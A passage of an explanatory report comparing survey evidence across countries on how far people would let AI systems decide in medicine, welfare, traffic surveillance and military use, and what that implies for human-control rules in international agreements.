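# How willingness to let AI decide differs between countries, and what that means for international agreements

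## What it means to let AI decide, and how surveys ask about it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems, meaning software that learns from data and then makes predictions or decisions, now help make choices that people used to make alone, such as diagnosing a patient, deciding who qualifies for a welfare benefit, or selecting what a weapon should attack. Delegation means handing such a choice to an AI system, whether a person only asks for its advice or lets it act without approval. Attitudes toward this appear to differ between countries. For example, Dreksler, Law and colleagues noted in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (2025), an overview of opinion research, that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the United States and Great Britain. Whether such differences matter for international rules depends first on what people are agreeing to when they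 tell a pollster that they accept AI.

### The steps of delegation

Take a medical diagnosis. A hospital can give an AI system four different amounts of authority over it:

- Advice: the doctor makes the diagnosis and may ask the system for a suggestion, which the doctor is free to ignore.
- Human in the loop: the system proposes a diagnosis, and nothing happens until a doctor approves it.
- Human veto: the system makes the diagnosis and treatment begins on that basis, while a doctor watches and can step in. Researchers often call this a human on the loop.
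- Full autonomy: the system makes the diagnosis and acts on it, and no person approves the individual case.

A welfare office could hand over the assessment of a claim in the same four ways. Human approval and human veto differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If an overworked doctor never reviews the AI's diagnoses, none of them take effect under a rule of prior approval, but all of them do under a right of veto.

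Researchers draw these lines in different places. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) asked representative samples of the Swiss population about seven decisions, including a diagnosis based on a patient's medical data. For each decision, respondents chose the best of four arrangements: AI only, an AI decision with human oversight, a human decision with AI advice, or humans only. The human oversight option was worded "a human should always check the decision and intervene if necessary". Respondents who chose it could have wanted a human to approve every decision ("always check") or only to have a veto ("intervene if necessary").

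A single scale is also a poor fit for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues argued that delegating a whole task to an agent differs from taking advice, because the system may plan and act as well as recommend. They asked 289 American adults who had already used AI how much of a task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, with answers ranging from "none" to "the entire amount". This measures how much work people would hand over, but not how much they would let the AI decide. Someone may want an agent to do all the work of planning a trip and still insist on approving the booking, so the researchers asked separately how far the AI should take the lead.

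### Trust, use, acceptance and authority

Surveys often mix four attitudes to AI that a person can hold separately: trust, use, acceptance and willingness to give it authority. A patient who trusts an AI system is willing to rely on its reading of a scan. That patient may still not use AI to look up symptoms, accept the hospital's use of it on other patients, or be willing to let its diagnosis stand without a doctor. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies of public attitudes, observed that terms such as perception, attitude, acceptance and trust are often used interchangeably although they mean different things.

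*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), the largest survey of trust in AI, asked more than 48,000 people in 47 countries about all four attitudes. Their answers varied widely.

| Attitude | What respondents answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Whether they intentionally use AI on a regular basis | 66% do |
| Trust | "How willing are you to trust AI", for a given application | 46% are willing |
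| Acceptance | "To what extent do you accept/approve the use of AI", for a given application | 72% accept it at least moderately |
| Authority | Which split between humans and AI is most acceptable in managerial decisions (employees only) | 2% choose AI alone |

The public seems at ease with AI judging by the acceptance figure alone, but wary judging by the trust figure alone. The attitudes are related, but not closely enough for one to stand in for another. Trust had a correlation of 0.70 with acceptance (where 1 is a perfect match) and 0.48 with use. The second correlation means that differences in trust account statistically for only about a quarter of the differences in use.

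Only employees answered the question in the last row of the table, and it concerned hiring, promotion, pay and the allocation of work, so wording alone does not explain the drop from 72% to 2%. The most popular answer, chosen by 45%, was a split of 75% human and 25% AI. That could mean that the AI settles a quarter of the cases alone, or that it has a small influence on all of them.

The Swiss survey gives a cleaner test because the same respondents answered two questions about the same decisions. Besides choosing an arrangement, they rated how acceptable it would be "if this decision was made by an AI system". In the summer of 2023, averaged over the seven decisions, 32% of the answers were "rather" or "definitely" acceptable, but only 7% of the choices were for AI alone. So at least roughly a quarter of the answers came from people who accepted a decision by AI but chose an arrangement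 that included a person. About 52% of the answers rated a decision by AI as unacceptable, but only 26% of the choices excluded AI, so about another quarter came from people who rejected AI as the decision-maker but still wanted it involved. One likely reason is that the acceptability question did not mention a human check, so respondents had to imagine whether there was one.

Trust in AI and willingness to give it authority also differ in medicine. Gillespie and colleagues found that healthcare was the most trusted application of AI in 42 of their 47 countries, while Baumann and colleagues found that diagnosis was among the decisions over which the Swiss wanted the most human control. These results are compatible if people who trust AI in healthcare picture a doctor using it. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that part of the trust comes from confidence in the medical profession. Survey questions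 about authority therefore need more direct wording. *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026), a study of 35 countries, used the statement "I would let myself be diagnosed by an AI generated doctor", though even this leaves open whether a human doctor would see the result.

Attitudes towards a use of AI are also a poor guide to behaviour. Dreksler and colleagues warned that people who support a use may not intend to take it up, and that those who oppose one may never act on their opposition, politically or otherwise.

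Psychologists have identified two opposite reactions to machine advice. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) defines algorithm aversion as the tendency to resist relying on an algorithm even when it outperforms human judgment. It defines algorithm appreciation as the tendency to follow the same advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm than from a person. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies), aimed to reconcile the two. According to MIT Sloan, it drew on more than 160 studies and found appreciation where people thought the AI more capable than humans and the task did not call for personal treatment, as in forecasting sales. In another meta-analysis, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled experiments on consumers and found a mild aversion on average, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They argued that the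 resistance is often an artifact of how researchers study it.

### The kinds of evidence

Most of what researchers know comes from opinion polls. Nearly 60% of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed were surveys. In a poll, researchers ask a sample of people fixed questions and report the share who gave each answer, so the poll's value depends heavily on who is in the sample. Of the 112 surveys for which Dreksler and colleagues had this information, 18% drew respondents at random from the population, and 43% recruited people online without any quota or adjustment to make the sample resemble the population. Some polls cover several countries. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), for example, reports a poll on military AI of 1,000 people in each of nine countries. Such polls also rely on measurement invariance, meaning that the questions measure the same thing in the same way in every country.

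Poll results also go out of date quickly. Between early 2022 and the summer of 2023, a period that included ChatGPT's release, the share of Swiss answers saying that only humans should make a decision rose from 18% to 26%. The two waves surveyed different people, and the comparison cannot prove that ChatGPT caused the rise, but a change of that size within 17 months is a reason to check the date of any figure.

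A survey experiment can provide better evidence about causes. Researchers write several versions of a short scenario, called a vignette, and randomly assign them to respondents, so that differences between the groups can be attributed to the text. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, did this with 1,198 people in the United Kingdom. Each person read about welfare claims, tax administration and bail decisions. One version of each scenario described officials doing the work as they do now. Another described AI doing routine parts of it and stressed the benefits. Three more kept the benefits and each added a paragraph on a different risk: that the state would come to depend on AI, that nobody could properly challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

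Reading about the benefits alone raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also made people feel less in control, as measured by agreement with statements such as "In this country, we are losing control over the important decisions of government". When the text also included a risk, the sense of lost control rose to about 5.4 on a seven-point scale, from 4.14 among those who read about human officials, and between 66% and 71% of respondents wanted less AI in government. The experiment shows that answers to a poll question about "AI in government", without further detail, will depend on what respondents have in mind. It cannot show that people fear the faults of AI more than those of a bureaucracy, because none of the versions dwelt on the failings of human officials.

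Structured online dialogues are designed to bring out people's reasoning. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes how a moderator sends participants messages, survey questions and open prompts. Participants answer the open prompts in their own words, then vote on whether they agree with other people's answers or choose between pairs of them. A session usually has about ten open prompts and takes 15 to 60 minutes.

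The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that gathers public views on how to govern AI, runs a series of this type called the Global Dialogues. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. In the ninth round, 36.6% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives, but only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide community matters for them. Only 8.4% wanted another human to decide for them, so the reluctance was largely about giving up a say to anyone. The participants were mostly under 35, urban and comfortable online, and the organisers do not present the round as a representative poll of any country.

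The way a question is asked can itself produce a demand for human control. *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, the organisers' summary of the sixth round, reports that around eight in ten participants preferred systems that ask permission before acting in high-stakes settings, even if that made them slower. When Wheeler and colleagues let their American respondents describe in their own words how an AI should do a task, only 9% of the answers explicitly included a right to review, approve or override. The two results do not contradict each other, because many of Wheeler and colleagues' tasks were everyday ones and people who wanted no AI at all did not get the question. But many people who would choose human approval from a list may not think to ask for it.

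### Human-control requirements

A human-control requirement is a rule in a law or agreement that a person must make, approve or be able to stop certain decisions. If a person must make the decision, AI can only advise. If a person must approve it, there is a human in the loop, and if a person must only be able to stop it, AI can act unless someone vetoes the decision. Full autonomy would violate all three kinds of rule. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Baumann and colleagues criticized European regulation for describing such oversight only at a high level. States have also held talks in Geneva on human control over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action.

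Negotiators have reason to care what the public accepts, because a government that signs an agreement usually has to defend it at home and often has to get it through parliament. If voters are content for people to have only a veto over AI decisions, their government has little domestic reason to insist that people approve every decision, and may face complaints about slower hospitals or a weaker army if it insists. If voters want people to approve every decision, an agreement that requires less may be hard to ratify. All this assumes that opinion on AI is firm enough, and important enough to voters, to affect what governments do, and survey answers alone cannot establish that.

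Three positions can be drawn from the literature, though few authors hold any of them in full. The first is that publics differ so widely in what they would let AI decide that their governments will want different rules. The second is that publics differ in their enthusiasm for AI but share the same limits, and want a person to have the final say wherever the stakes are high. The third is that governments decide the rules according to their own interests, whatever their publics think.

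## The case that publics differ widely

On some questions about letting AI decide, most people in one country say yes and most people in another say no. Those who think publics differ widely can also point out that much the same countries rank high and low in surveys by different research teams, and that large gaps remain after researchers adjust for differences in who was sampled in each country. In an experiment on traffic cameras, Chinese and Western respondents differed over cameras with AI but hardly at all over cameras without it.

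### Four roles in 35 countries

The widest gaps appear in the study of 35 countries by Yankouskaya and colleagues. They analysed an online survey of 35,018 adult internet users, which Ithra, a cultural centre in Saudi Arabia, ran with a polling firm in July and August 2023. They dropped everyone who had completed less than half of the survey, which left 30,994 people. Respondents rated four statements, each about letting AI fill a role that normally belongs to a person, on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers counted "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree" as willingness.

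| Role | What respondents agreed to | Least willing country | Average of 35 countries | Most willing country | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | "I would let myself be diagnosed by an AI generated doctor" | 25.6% | 45.3% | 71.3% | 45.7 |
| Teacher | "I would let my child be taught by an AI generated school teacher" | 24.9% | 49.8% | 77.4% | 52.5 |
| Mental-health adviser | Using an AI service such as a chatbot "to talk through a minor mental health challenge" | 33.0% | 60.6% | 85.9% | 52.9 |
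| Companion | Using an AI companion "to support me in day-to-day tasks" | 50.8% | 75.7% | 89.2% | 38.4 |

In the least willing country, about one person in four would let an AI doctor diagnose them, compared with seven in ten in the most willing. These gaps are large enough to reverse the usual ranking of the roles. Diagnosis by an AI doctor is much more serious than help with daily tasks from an AI companion, yet a larger share of people accepted the doctor in the country most willing to accept one (71.3%) than accepted the companion in the country least willing to accept one (50.8%).

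Most countries lie closer together than these extremes. The standard deviation between countries, which measures how far a typical country is from the average, was 12 points for the doctor and 16 for the mental-health adviser. If the countries follow a bell curve, two picked at random would differ by about 14 points on average on the AI doctor.

Yankouskaya and colleagues report very high willingness across the roles in Egypt and much lower willingness in France. In their adjusted figures, explained below, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, India and China are near the top, France, Sweden and the United Kingdom are near the bottom, and Mexico, Brazil and South Korea are in between. According to mHealthSpot's *Millions willing to trust AI with therapy, teaching their children*, a news item on the study, 25% of people in the UK would trust AI as their doctor, 25% would let it teach their children and 41%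 would use it for therapy. The doctor and teacher figures are about as low as in any of the 35 countries.

A raw gap between two countries could simply mean that their samples contain different kinds of people, such as more optimists or more people who trust what they read online. Yankouskaya and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to estimate how willing people in each country would be if they were alike in gender, anxiety, loneliness, life satisfaction, optimism and trust in online information. Accounting for these traits reduced the variance between countries by about 28%, but predicted willingness still differed by nearly 30 percentage points between the highest and lowest countries.

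That difference is large compared with the effect of any personal trait in the study. Trust in online information had the strongest effect. People one standard deviation above average on it were 24 points more likely to accept an AI doctor than people one standard deviation below. Men were 14.5 points more likely than women to accept one. So where people lived mattered at least as much as any personal trait the survey measured.

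However, the adjusted gap includes every difference between countries that the model left out, so it is not a measure of national culture. The researchers list religiosity, education and employment as missing, and they also had no data on institutions or the quality of public services. Differences in how people understood the statements would also be part of the gap.

People within each country also disagree with one another. The variances in the study imply that, after the adjustment, differences between countries make up only about 7% of all the variation in answers, while lasting differences between people within the same country make up more than five times as much. National averages can differ while each country still has many people on either side. Supporters of the view that publics differ widely can reasonably reply that elections and parliamentary votes depend on where the majority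 lies. If 35% of people in one country and 65% in another would accept an AI doctor, the two countries contain many people who agree with each other, but their governments face opposite majorities.

People who would give AI one of the four roles also tended to be willing to give it the others, so much so that a single underlying willingness describes the answers well. Differences between publics are therefore unlikely to result from a quirk in one statement, such as the one about doctors or the one about teachers.

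The study has some weaknesses that matter here. The answer scale had no middle option, so people without a firm view had to pick a side, and a hesitant "somewhat agree" counts as much as an enthusiastic yes. The companion statement was vague, as the researchers acknowledge. Neuroscience News, which carried the university's press release, reported that three quarters of people would use AI "as a companion and a friend", but the statement mentioned only support with everyday tasks, which could describe a calendar assistant. Online surveys also tend to reach people who are more urban, educated and used to technology, which could inflate willingness. Yankouskaya and colleagues say the survey's design and weighting were not suited to explaining why countries differ. The answers date from the summer of 2023, when many respondents had little experience of AI chatbots.

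### Trust and acceptance in 47 countries

More than a year later, a second team, Gillespie and colleagues, found a similar pattern with different questions. Between November 2024 and January 2025, they surveyed about a thousand people in each of 47 countries. They sorted the countries into advanced and emerging economies using the International Monetary Fund's classification. China counts as emerging because its income per head is well below that of rich countries.

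Gillespie and colleagues found that 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. They defined trust as willingness to rely on what an AI system produces or to share information with it. Acceptance was also higher in emerging economies, at 84% compared with 65%. These acceptance figures understate the difference because they include everyone who accepted AI at least "moderately". The share who accepted it "highly" or "completely" was at least 49% in Nigeria, India, Egypt, China, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, but only 15% to 17% in New Zealand and Australia.

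The national averages show the same spread. On the acceptance scale, 2 means "slightly", 3 "moderately" and 4 "highly". On the trust scale, 4 means neither willing nor unwilling.

| Country | Economy | Average acceptance (1 to 5) | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Emerging | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| India | Emerging | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| China | Emerging | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| Egypt | Emerging | 3.7 | 4.9 |
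| Saudi Arabia | Emerging | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Brazil | Emerging | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Norway | Advanced | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Poland | Emerging | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Japan | Advanced | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| United States | Advanced | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| United Kingdom | Advanced | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| France | Advanced | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Finland | Advanced | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Australia | Advanced | 2.5 | 3.6 |

Average acceptance of AI was just below "highly" in Nigeria and between "slightly" and "moderately" in Australia. But emerging and advanced economies overlap. Norwegians trusted AI as much as Brazilians did, and Poles trusted it no more than Americans did. Much of the contrast between the two groups comes from the six emerging economies with the highest acceptance. Attitudes also differ within East Asia, so the division is not between East and West. In China, more than 80% of people felt optimistic and excited about AI and 43% felt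 worried, while in Japan 70% felt worried and only 37% felt excited.

Gillespie and colleagues asked each respondent to consider one use of AI, which was assigned at random and came with a description. The options were generative AI (which produces text or other content on request), AI in healthcare, AI in human resources, and AI in general. They described healthcare AI as informing decisions about diagnosis and treatment, and human resources AI as informing decisions about hiring and promotion. In both descriptions, AI does little more than advise, so the answers are weak evidence of whether people would accept fully autonomous AI.

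This survey best supports the view that publics differ by agreeing closely with the earlier one. Egypt, India, China and Saudi Arabia are high in both, and France, Sweden and the United Kingdom are low in both, even though the questions, pollsters and dates were different. This agreement makes it unlikely that the order of countries comes from one odd question or one bad sample. It is weaker evidence against faults that the surveys share, and both recruited respondents online. Gillespie and colleagues checked whether differences in age and education could explain the national gaps and found that the pattern held. But that check does not account for the views of people without internet access, who are far more numerous in Nigeria than in Norway.

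The gaps between countries have also lasted. Gillespie and colleagues had asked people in 17 of these countries about AI in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. By the end of 2024, average willingness to rely on AI had fallen from 4.3 to 4.0 on the seven-point scale, as publics almost everywhere became warier while getting to know AI. India had the highest average in both years, at 5.4 and then 5.2, and the lowest was Finland's 3.4 in 2022 and Japan's 3.3 in 2024. The gap between highest and lowest therefore barely changed, from 2.0 points to 1.9. The two rounds questioned different people, so they show only broad trends, but they give no sign that familiarity is bringing countries closer together.

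### The mood since 2025

More recent figures come from the AI Monitor, a yearly survey by the polling company Ipsos. *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) reports that in 2025, 52% of people across 30 countries said that products and services using AI excited them, and 53% said that AI made them nervous. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, again finds the two feelings nearly level worldwide. Ipsos adds that attitudes have moved little since a sudden change between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the arrival of ChatGPT. Small changes in the average between 2025 and 2026 are hard to interpret because the list of countries changed.

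The regional order has also stayed the same. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of data on AI, describes Southeast Asian countries as consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it, with North America and Europe more sceptical. It also reports growing nervousness. The report adds evidence on Southeast Asia, where the survey by Gillespie and colleagues covered only Singapore. However, it draws on the Ipsos and Melbourne surveys, among others, so it does not independently confirm the other results.

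Being excited about AI is very different from being willing to let it decide. Ipsos found that people increasingly feel excited and nervous at the same time, so a nervous public may still be willing. The AI Monitor is most useful for checking that the broad order of regions still holds in 2026, but it cannot show how much authority people in any region would give an AI system.

### Traffic cameras in China, Europe and the United States

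General questions about AI leave respondents to imagine what the system does. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Eyes on the Road*, avoided this by describing three ways of watching the same roads:

- Conventional surveillance: human operators watch the camera footage and alert someone when they see an accident.
- AI surveillance: an AI system analyses the footage, recognises accidents and traffic violations, and picks out information about the vehicles and pedestrians involved. Security officers then act on what it reports.
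- AI surveillance with public shaming: the system also uses facial recognition to identify offenders, and roadside screens show their faces, names and ID details.

Every participant rated all three, in varying order. The 601 valid responses came from 197 people in China, 201 in Europe and 203 in the United States. Four statements measured acceptance on a scale from 1 to 7. Two were favourable, including "I like this system", and two were unfavourable, saying that such systems should be illegal and that the respondent did not want one in their city. The researchers reversed the scores of the unfavourable pair so that a higher average means more acceptance, and adjusted the results for age and gender.

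| Average acceptance (1 to 7) | China | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional surveillance | 4.99 | 4.93 | 4.86 |
| AI surveillance | 5.04 | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| AI surveillance with public shaming | 4.77 | 3.01 | 3.18 |

The top row makes this experiment valuable because it shows that Chinese, European and American participants accepted conventional cameras equally. When AI took over the analysis, acceptance fell by about 0.9 points in Europe and 1.1 in the United States but did not fall in China. If the Chinese scores for AI cameras came from a habit of answering everything more favourably, as sceptics of international surveys often suspect of some countries, the scores for conventional cameras should have been higher too. The same comparison makes it hard to attribute the gap to a general Chinese liking for surveillance.

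Europeans and Americans also rated AI surveillance as riskier, less transparent and less capable of keeping roads safe than conventional surveillance. Chinese participants' ratings of the two did not differ significantly on any of these points.

Wang and colleagues report the regional gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Acceptance of AI surveillance was higher in China than in Europe (d = 1.04) and the United States (d = 1.30). For the version with public shaming, the gaps were 1.76 and 1.58 respectively. If the answers in each region follow a bell curve of the same width, a d of 1.04 means that the average Chinese participant was more accepting than about 85% of Europeans, and a d of 1.30 means more accepting than about 90% of Americans. Under the same assumption,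 a randomly chosen European participant would be more accepting than a randomly chosen Chinese participant nearly a quarter of the time.

Those percentages probably overstate the gap, though it is still substantial. For acceptance, every d in the paper is almost the same as the difference in points, so the researchers must have divided by a standard deviation of about one point. That matches the variation left after their model removed each person's general tendency to rate things high or low. The full standard deviation among people in the same region was larger, about 1.5 points judging by the paper's test statistics. Dividing by that instead gives a d of about 0.7 against Europe and 0.9 against the United States, which puts the average Chinese participant above roughly 75% of Europeans and 80% of Americans.

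The experiment also drew on a narrower sample than the two big surveys. Wang and colleagues recruited people through online platforms and by asking participants to pass the questionnaire on, so the three groups do not represent their populations. They collected no information on education. The questionnaire was available only in English and Chinese, so the European group probably consisted largely of people comfortable reading English. Each participant saw all three systems, but the researchers could not randomly assign where people grew up. The design therefore shows convincingly that AI made a difference to Western participants and little to Chinese ones, but it cannot show whether nationality, education, experience with such cameras or something else explains the contrast.

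### From different attitudes to different rules

Supporters of this view infer that governments will disagree about human-control requirements because their publics do. Suppose a draft agreement requires a doctor to approve every diagnosis an AI system proposes. A French or British minister could tell voters that the rule protects something they already want. An Egyptian or Indian minister, whose public is more willing to do without the doctor, might have to explain why patients should wait for one. To satisfy both governments, the agreement would have to require less human control or let each country set its own level. Wang and colleagues draw a mild version of this conclusion, suggesting that international frameworks may need to balance global principles such as transparency and accountability with sensitivity to local cultures.

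Public views on regulation, as distinct from enthusiasm for AI, give the inference some support. Gillespie and colleagues asked survey respondents whether current laws and regulations were adequate to make AI safe. On a seven-point scale, the average was 5.3 in India and 5.2 in China and Nigeria, compared with 3.4 in the United States and 3.2 in New Zealand. A public that thinks its own laws are sufficient gives its government little reason to take on new international obligations. However, satisfied respondents may be thinking of laws that are already strict, in which case an agreement would require little change from their government.

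Polls on other subjects also seem to show that publics differ widely. They include a 2021 poll on replacing members of parliament with an algorithm and later polls that found higher support for autonomous weapons in China. Some researchers have argued that willingness to let AI decide also varies with how democratic a country is. If so, the disagreement would follow a division that already exists between states in other negotiations.

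The weakest step is from attitudes to treaties, because none of these surveys asked about a treaty. The closest question is in the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, where 76% of people wanted international laws on AI, with a clear majority in every country. People want some kind of international rule even where they trust AI most, but the answers don't show what they want the rule to say. The traffic experiment included a related statement, that such systems should be illegal, but it concerns a domestic ban and makes up only a quarter of the acceptance score.

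Being willing to use AI also doesn't mean opposing a rule about it. An Egyptian who would let an AI doctor make a diagnosis may be happy for the law to require a human signature. Many respondents in the Swiss survey held both views. If that combination is common in Egypt, India and China, the gaps in willingness could cause little trouble in a negotiation, even if they are as wide as they look. To find out, pollsters would have to ask people in several countries whether they would support an agreement that requires human approval, and whether they would still support it if it meant longer waits for treatment or if rival countries refused to sign.

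## The case that publics share the same limits

The surveys that show wide gaps between countries mostly measure how much people trust AI or would use it. Agreements on human control concern the gravest decisions, and on those, according to the second view, publics agree much more. An Egyptian who would welcome an AI doctor and a French patient who would refuse one may still agree that no machine should decide alone to kill somebody. If this view is right, negotiators only need to write down a limit that most voters already hold, even if voters in different countries feel differently about AI.

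Some of the civilian evidence fits this view. Across the 35 countries in the study of AI roles, people were on average most willing to accept AI as a companion and least willing to accept it as a doctor. In the 47-country trust survey, only 2% of employees wanted AI alone to make managerial decisions.

But publics can rank the uses of AI in the same order without sharing a limit. People in two countries may both rate autonomous weapons as the least acceptable use, while only one public finds them intolerable. Negotiators can learn from a shared ranking which rule would meet the least resistance, but not whether every public wants that rule.

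### Six military uses in nine countries

The most detailed evidence comes from *Beyond Killer Robots*, a study by Andreas Jungherr, Antonia Schlude and Adrian Rauchfleisch of whether people object to military AI in general or mainly to machines that kill without human control. Ipsos surveyed 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries for the study between late January and early March 2026. The survey covered six uses of military AI that differ in whether they involve lethal force and in how much the AI does by itself.

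| | Decision support | Human in the loop | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not lethal | AI analyses satellite images to find enemy supply routes | AI recommends safe evacuation routes during combat | AI controls drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| Lethal | AI identifies possible targets for future air strikes | AI suggests attack options during combat | An AI-controlled defence system detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

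Respondents rated each use from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The table shows the average ratings, with the countries most accepting of the autonomous defence system at the top.

| Country | Satellite images | Evacuation routes | Jamming drones | Air-strike targets | Attack options | Autonomous defence system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.33 | 5.36 | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 |
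| China | 5.50 | 5.47 | 5.52 | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.20 | 5.21 | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.10 | 5.14 | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.08 | 5.06 | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 |
| United States | 5.22 | 5.15 | 4.99 | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 5.02 | 4.98 | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 5.10 | 4.91 | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 |
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.94 | 4.71 | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 |

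In all nine countries, the autonomous defence system received the lowest rating. The gap between it and the next-lowest use, AI that suggests attack options, ranged from 0.22 points in Taiwan to 0.65 in Germany. China's gap of 0.42 points was within the range of the democracies and larger than the gaps in Finland, Italy and Spain. People were much less bothered by autonomous systems that do not kill, and Chinese respondents rated the jamming drones highest of all six uses.

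These averages are better evidence that countries rank the uses in the same order than that they share a limit. The midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale is 4, not 3.5 as the paper states. Only the British average for the autonomous system, 3.89, is below 4, and the difference is within sampling error. Chinese respondents found the autonomous system about as appropriate (4.98) as British respondents found AI that recommends evacuation routes (4.94). Countries differed most over the autonomous system, the use on which they are supposed to share a limit. Its national averages span 1.17 points, compared with 0.46 for the satellite images.

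The average American answer on the autonomous system was near the middle of the seven-point scale, but many people must have found the system clearly appropriate and many others clearly inappropriate. The standard deviation was 1.97, close to the 2.0 it would have been if equal numbers of people had chosen each point.

The best evidence for a shared limit comes from another statement in the questionnaire, which rules out letting machines decide over life and death "without human control". Average agreement on a seven-point scale ranged from 5.49 in China to 6.17 in Germany. Respondents also found this principle easier to judge than the autonomous defence system. In France, 904 of the 1,000 respondents rated the principle, but only 674 rated the system.

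The same people may have strongly endorsed the principle and still leaned towards accepting the weapon because the description made it sound defensive. A "defence system" that destroys "enemy units" may have brought to mind a machine that shoots down incoming drones, not one that hunts people. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that the system they described is milder than the offensive weapons at the centre of the ethical debate. Another possible reason is that "human control" is broader than "human intervention". A commander who switches the system on, watches it and can switch it off has arguably kept control even if nobody approves the individual shots. If many respondents reasoned like this, they agree that people must stay in control but have not said whether that requires approval of each attack or only a veto, which a treaty would have to settle.

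The six descriptions also make it hard to tell what caused the drop. Only the last one mentions the absence of a human, and only in that one does anything get destroyed. In the other two lethal uses, the AI identifies targets or makes suggestions. Some respondents may have reacted to the destruction rather than to the missing human. A cleaner test would describe the same weapon twice, once with a person approving each attack and once without.

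The averages probably make publics look more accepting than they are, because they leave out people who gave no rating. About 12% of the 9,000 respondents rated none of the six uses, mostly because they chose "cannot assess". These respondents tended to see fewer benefits in AI and to object more strongly to lethal autonomy. "Cannot assess" made up 28.5% of the answers in France but only 6.6% in China, so part of the French–Chinese gap could come from doubtful French respondents who gave no rating.

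### What predicts support

Jungherr and colleagues also measured how much of the disagreement lies between countries. They averaged each person's six ratings and split the variance of these averages into a part between countries (0.079) and a part between people in the same country (1.57). The between-country share is 0.079 / (0.079 + 1.57), or about 5%, so two people from different countries would typically differ only 2% to 3% more than two people from the same country. This share is similar to the 7% in the study of 35 countries, and as in that study, majorities in different countries could still take opposite sides.

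Much of the remaining difference between countries reflects differences in their people's attitudes, age, gender and education. Accounting for these factors reduced the between-country variance by 48%, from 0.079 to 0.041. For example, the average Chinese rating of AI's benefits was 1.13 points higher than the Finnish one on a seven-point scale. Each extra point on that scale went with 0.45 points more support for military AI, so the difference in optimism predicts a gap in support of about 0.5 points. The actual gap was 0.6. Finnish and Chinese people who are equally optimistic about AI would therefore probably hold similar views on its military use.

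The next table shows how many points support rose or fell on the seven-point scale for a one-standard-deviation increase in each attitude, with the other attitudes held constant.

| Attitude | All six uses | Autonomous defence system |
|---|---|---|
| Sees benefits in AI | +0.63 | +0.74 |
| Hawkish on military force | +0.23 | +0.13 |
| Sees risks in AI | +0.13 | +0.19 |
| Confident in the international order | +0.13 | +0.05 |
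| Opposes lethal autonomy on principle | −0.02 | −0.17 |

The perceived benefits of AI had by far the strongest link with support. Respondents judged, for example, whether AI would bring economic growth to their country and help governments manage crises. None of these questions were about war. Hawkishness had the next strongest link. In this survey, a hawk is someone who thinks that war is sometimes necessary to protect a country's interests, or that a country needs a strong military to achieve anything in international politics.

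Moral opposition to lethal autonomy hardly predicted people's views of military AI overall, but it did predict lower support for the autonomous defence system. This is consistent with people holding a specific limit rather than a general dislike of military AI. Even for this system, though, optimism about AI was more than four times as strong a predictor as moral opposition. Optimism varies between countries and can change over time, so a limit that depends on it may not be very firm. Publics have grown warier of AI since ChatGPT appeared, which would strengthen the limit, but a series of popular AI products could weaken it.

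People who saw more risks in AI were also more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what Jungherr and colleagues had predicted. They suggest that some people may consider AI dangerous and conclude that their own army needs it because rival armies will have it. Others may see AI as powerful, for both good and ill. It is also possible that some respondents give high scores to almost everything. If the first explanation is right, fear of AI would make a treaty harder to reach, because it would lead voters to want the weapons rather than a ban. The survey, taken at a single point in time, cannot separate these explanations.

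Geopolitics mattered less. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were slightly more supportive of military AI. In the United States and the United Kingdom, support was slightly higher among people who trusted the United States to behave responsibly. The survey did not include Ukraine, Russia, Israel or India, so it provides little evidence about publics at war or about some of the countries where earlier polls found the most support for autonomous weapons.

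### Polls on "killer robots" from 2017 to 2021

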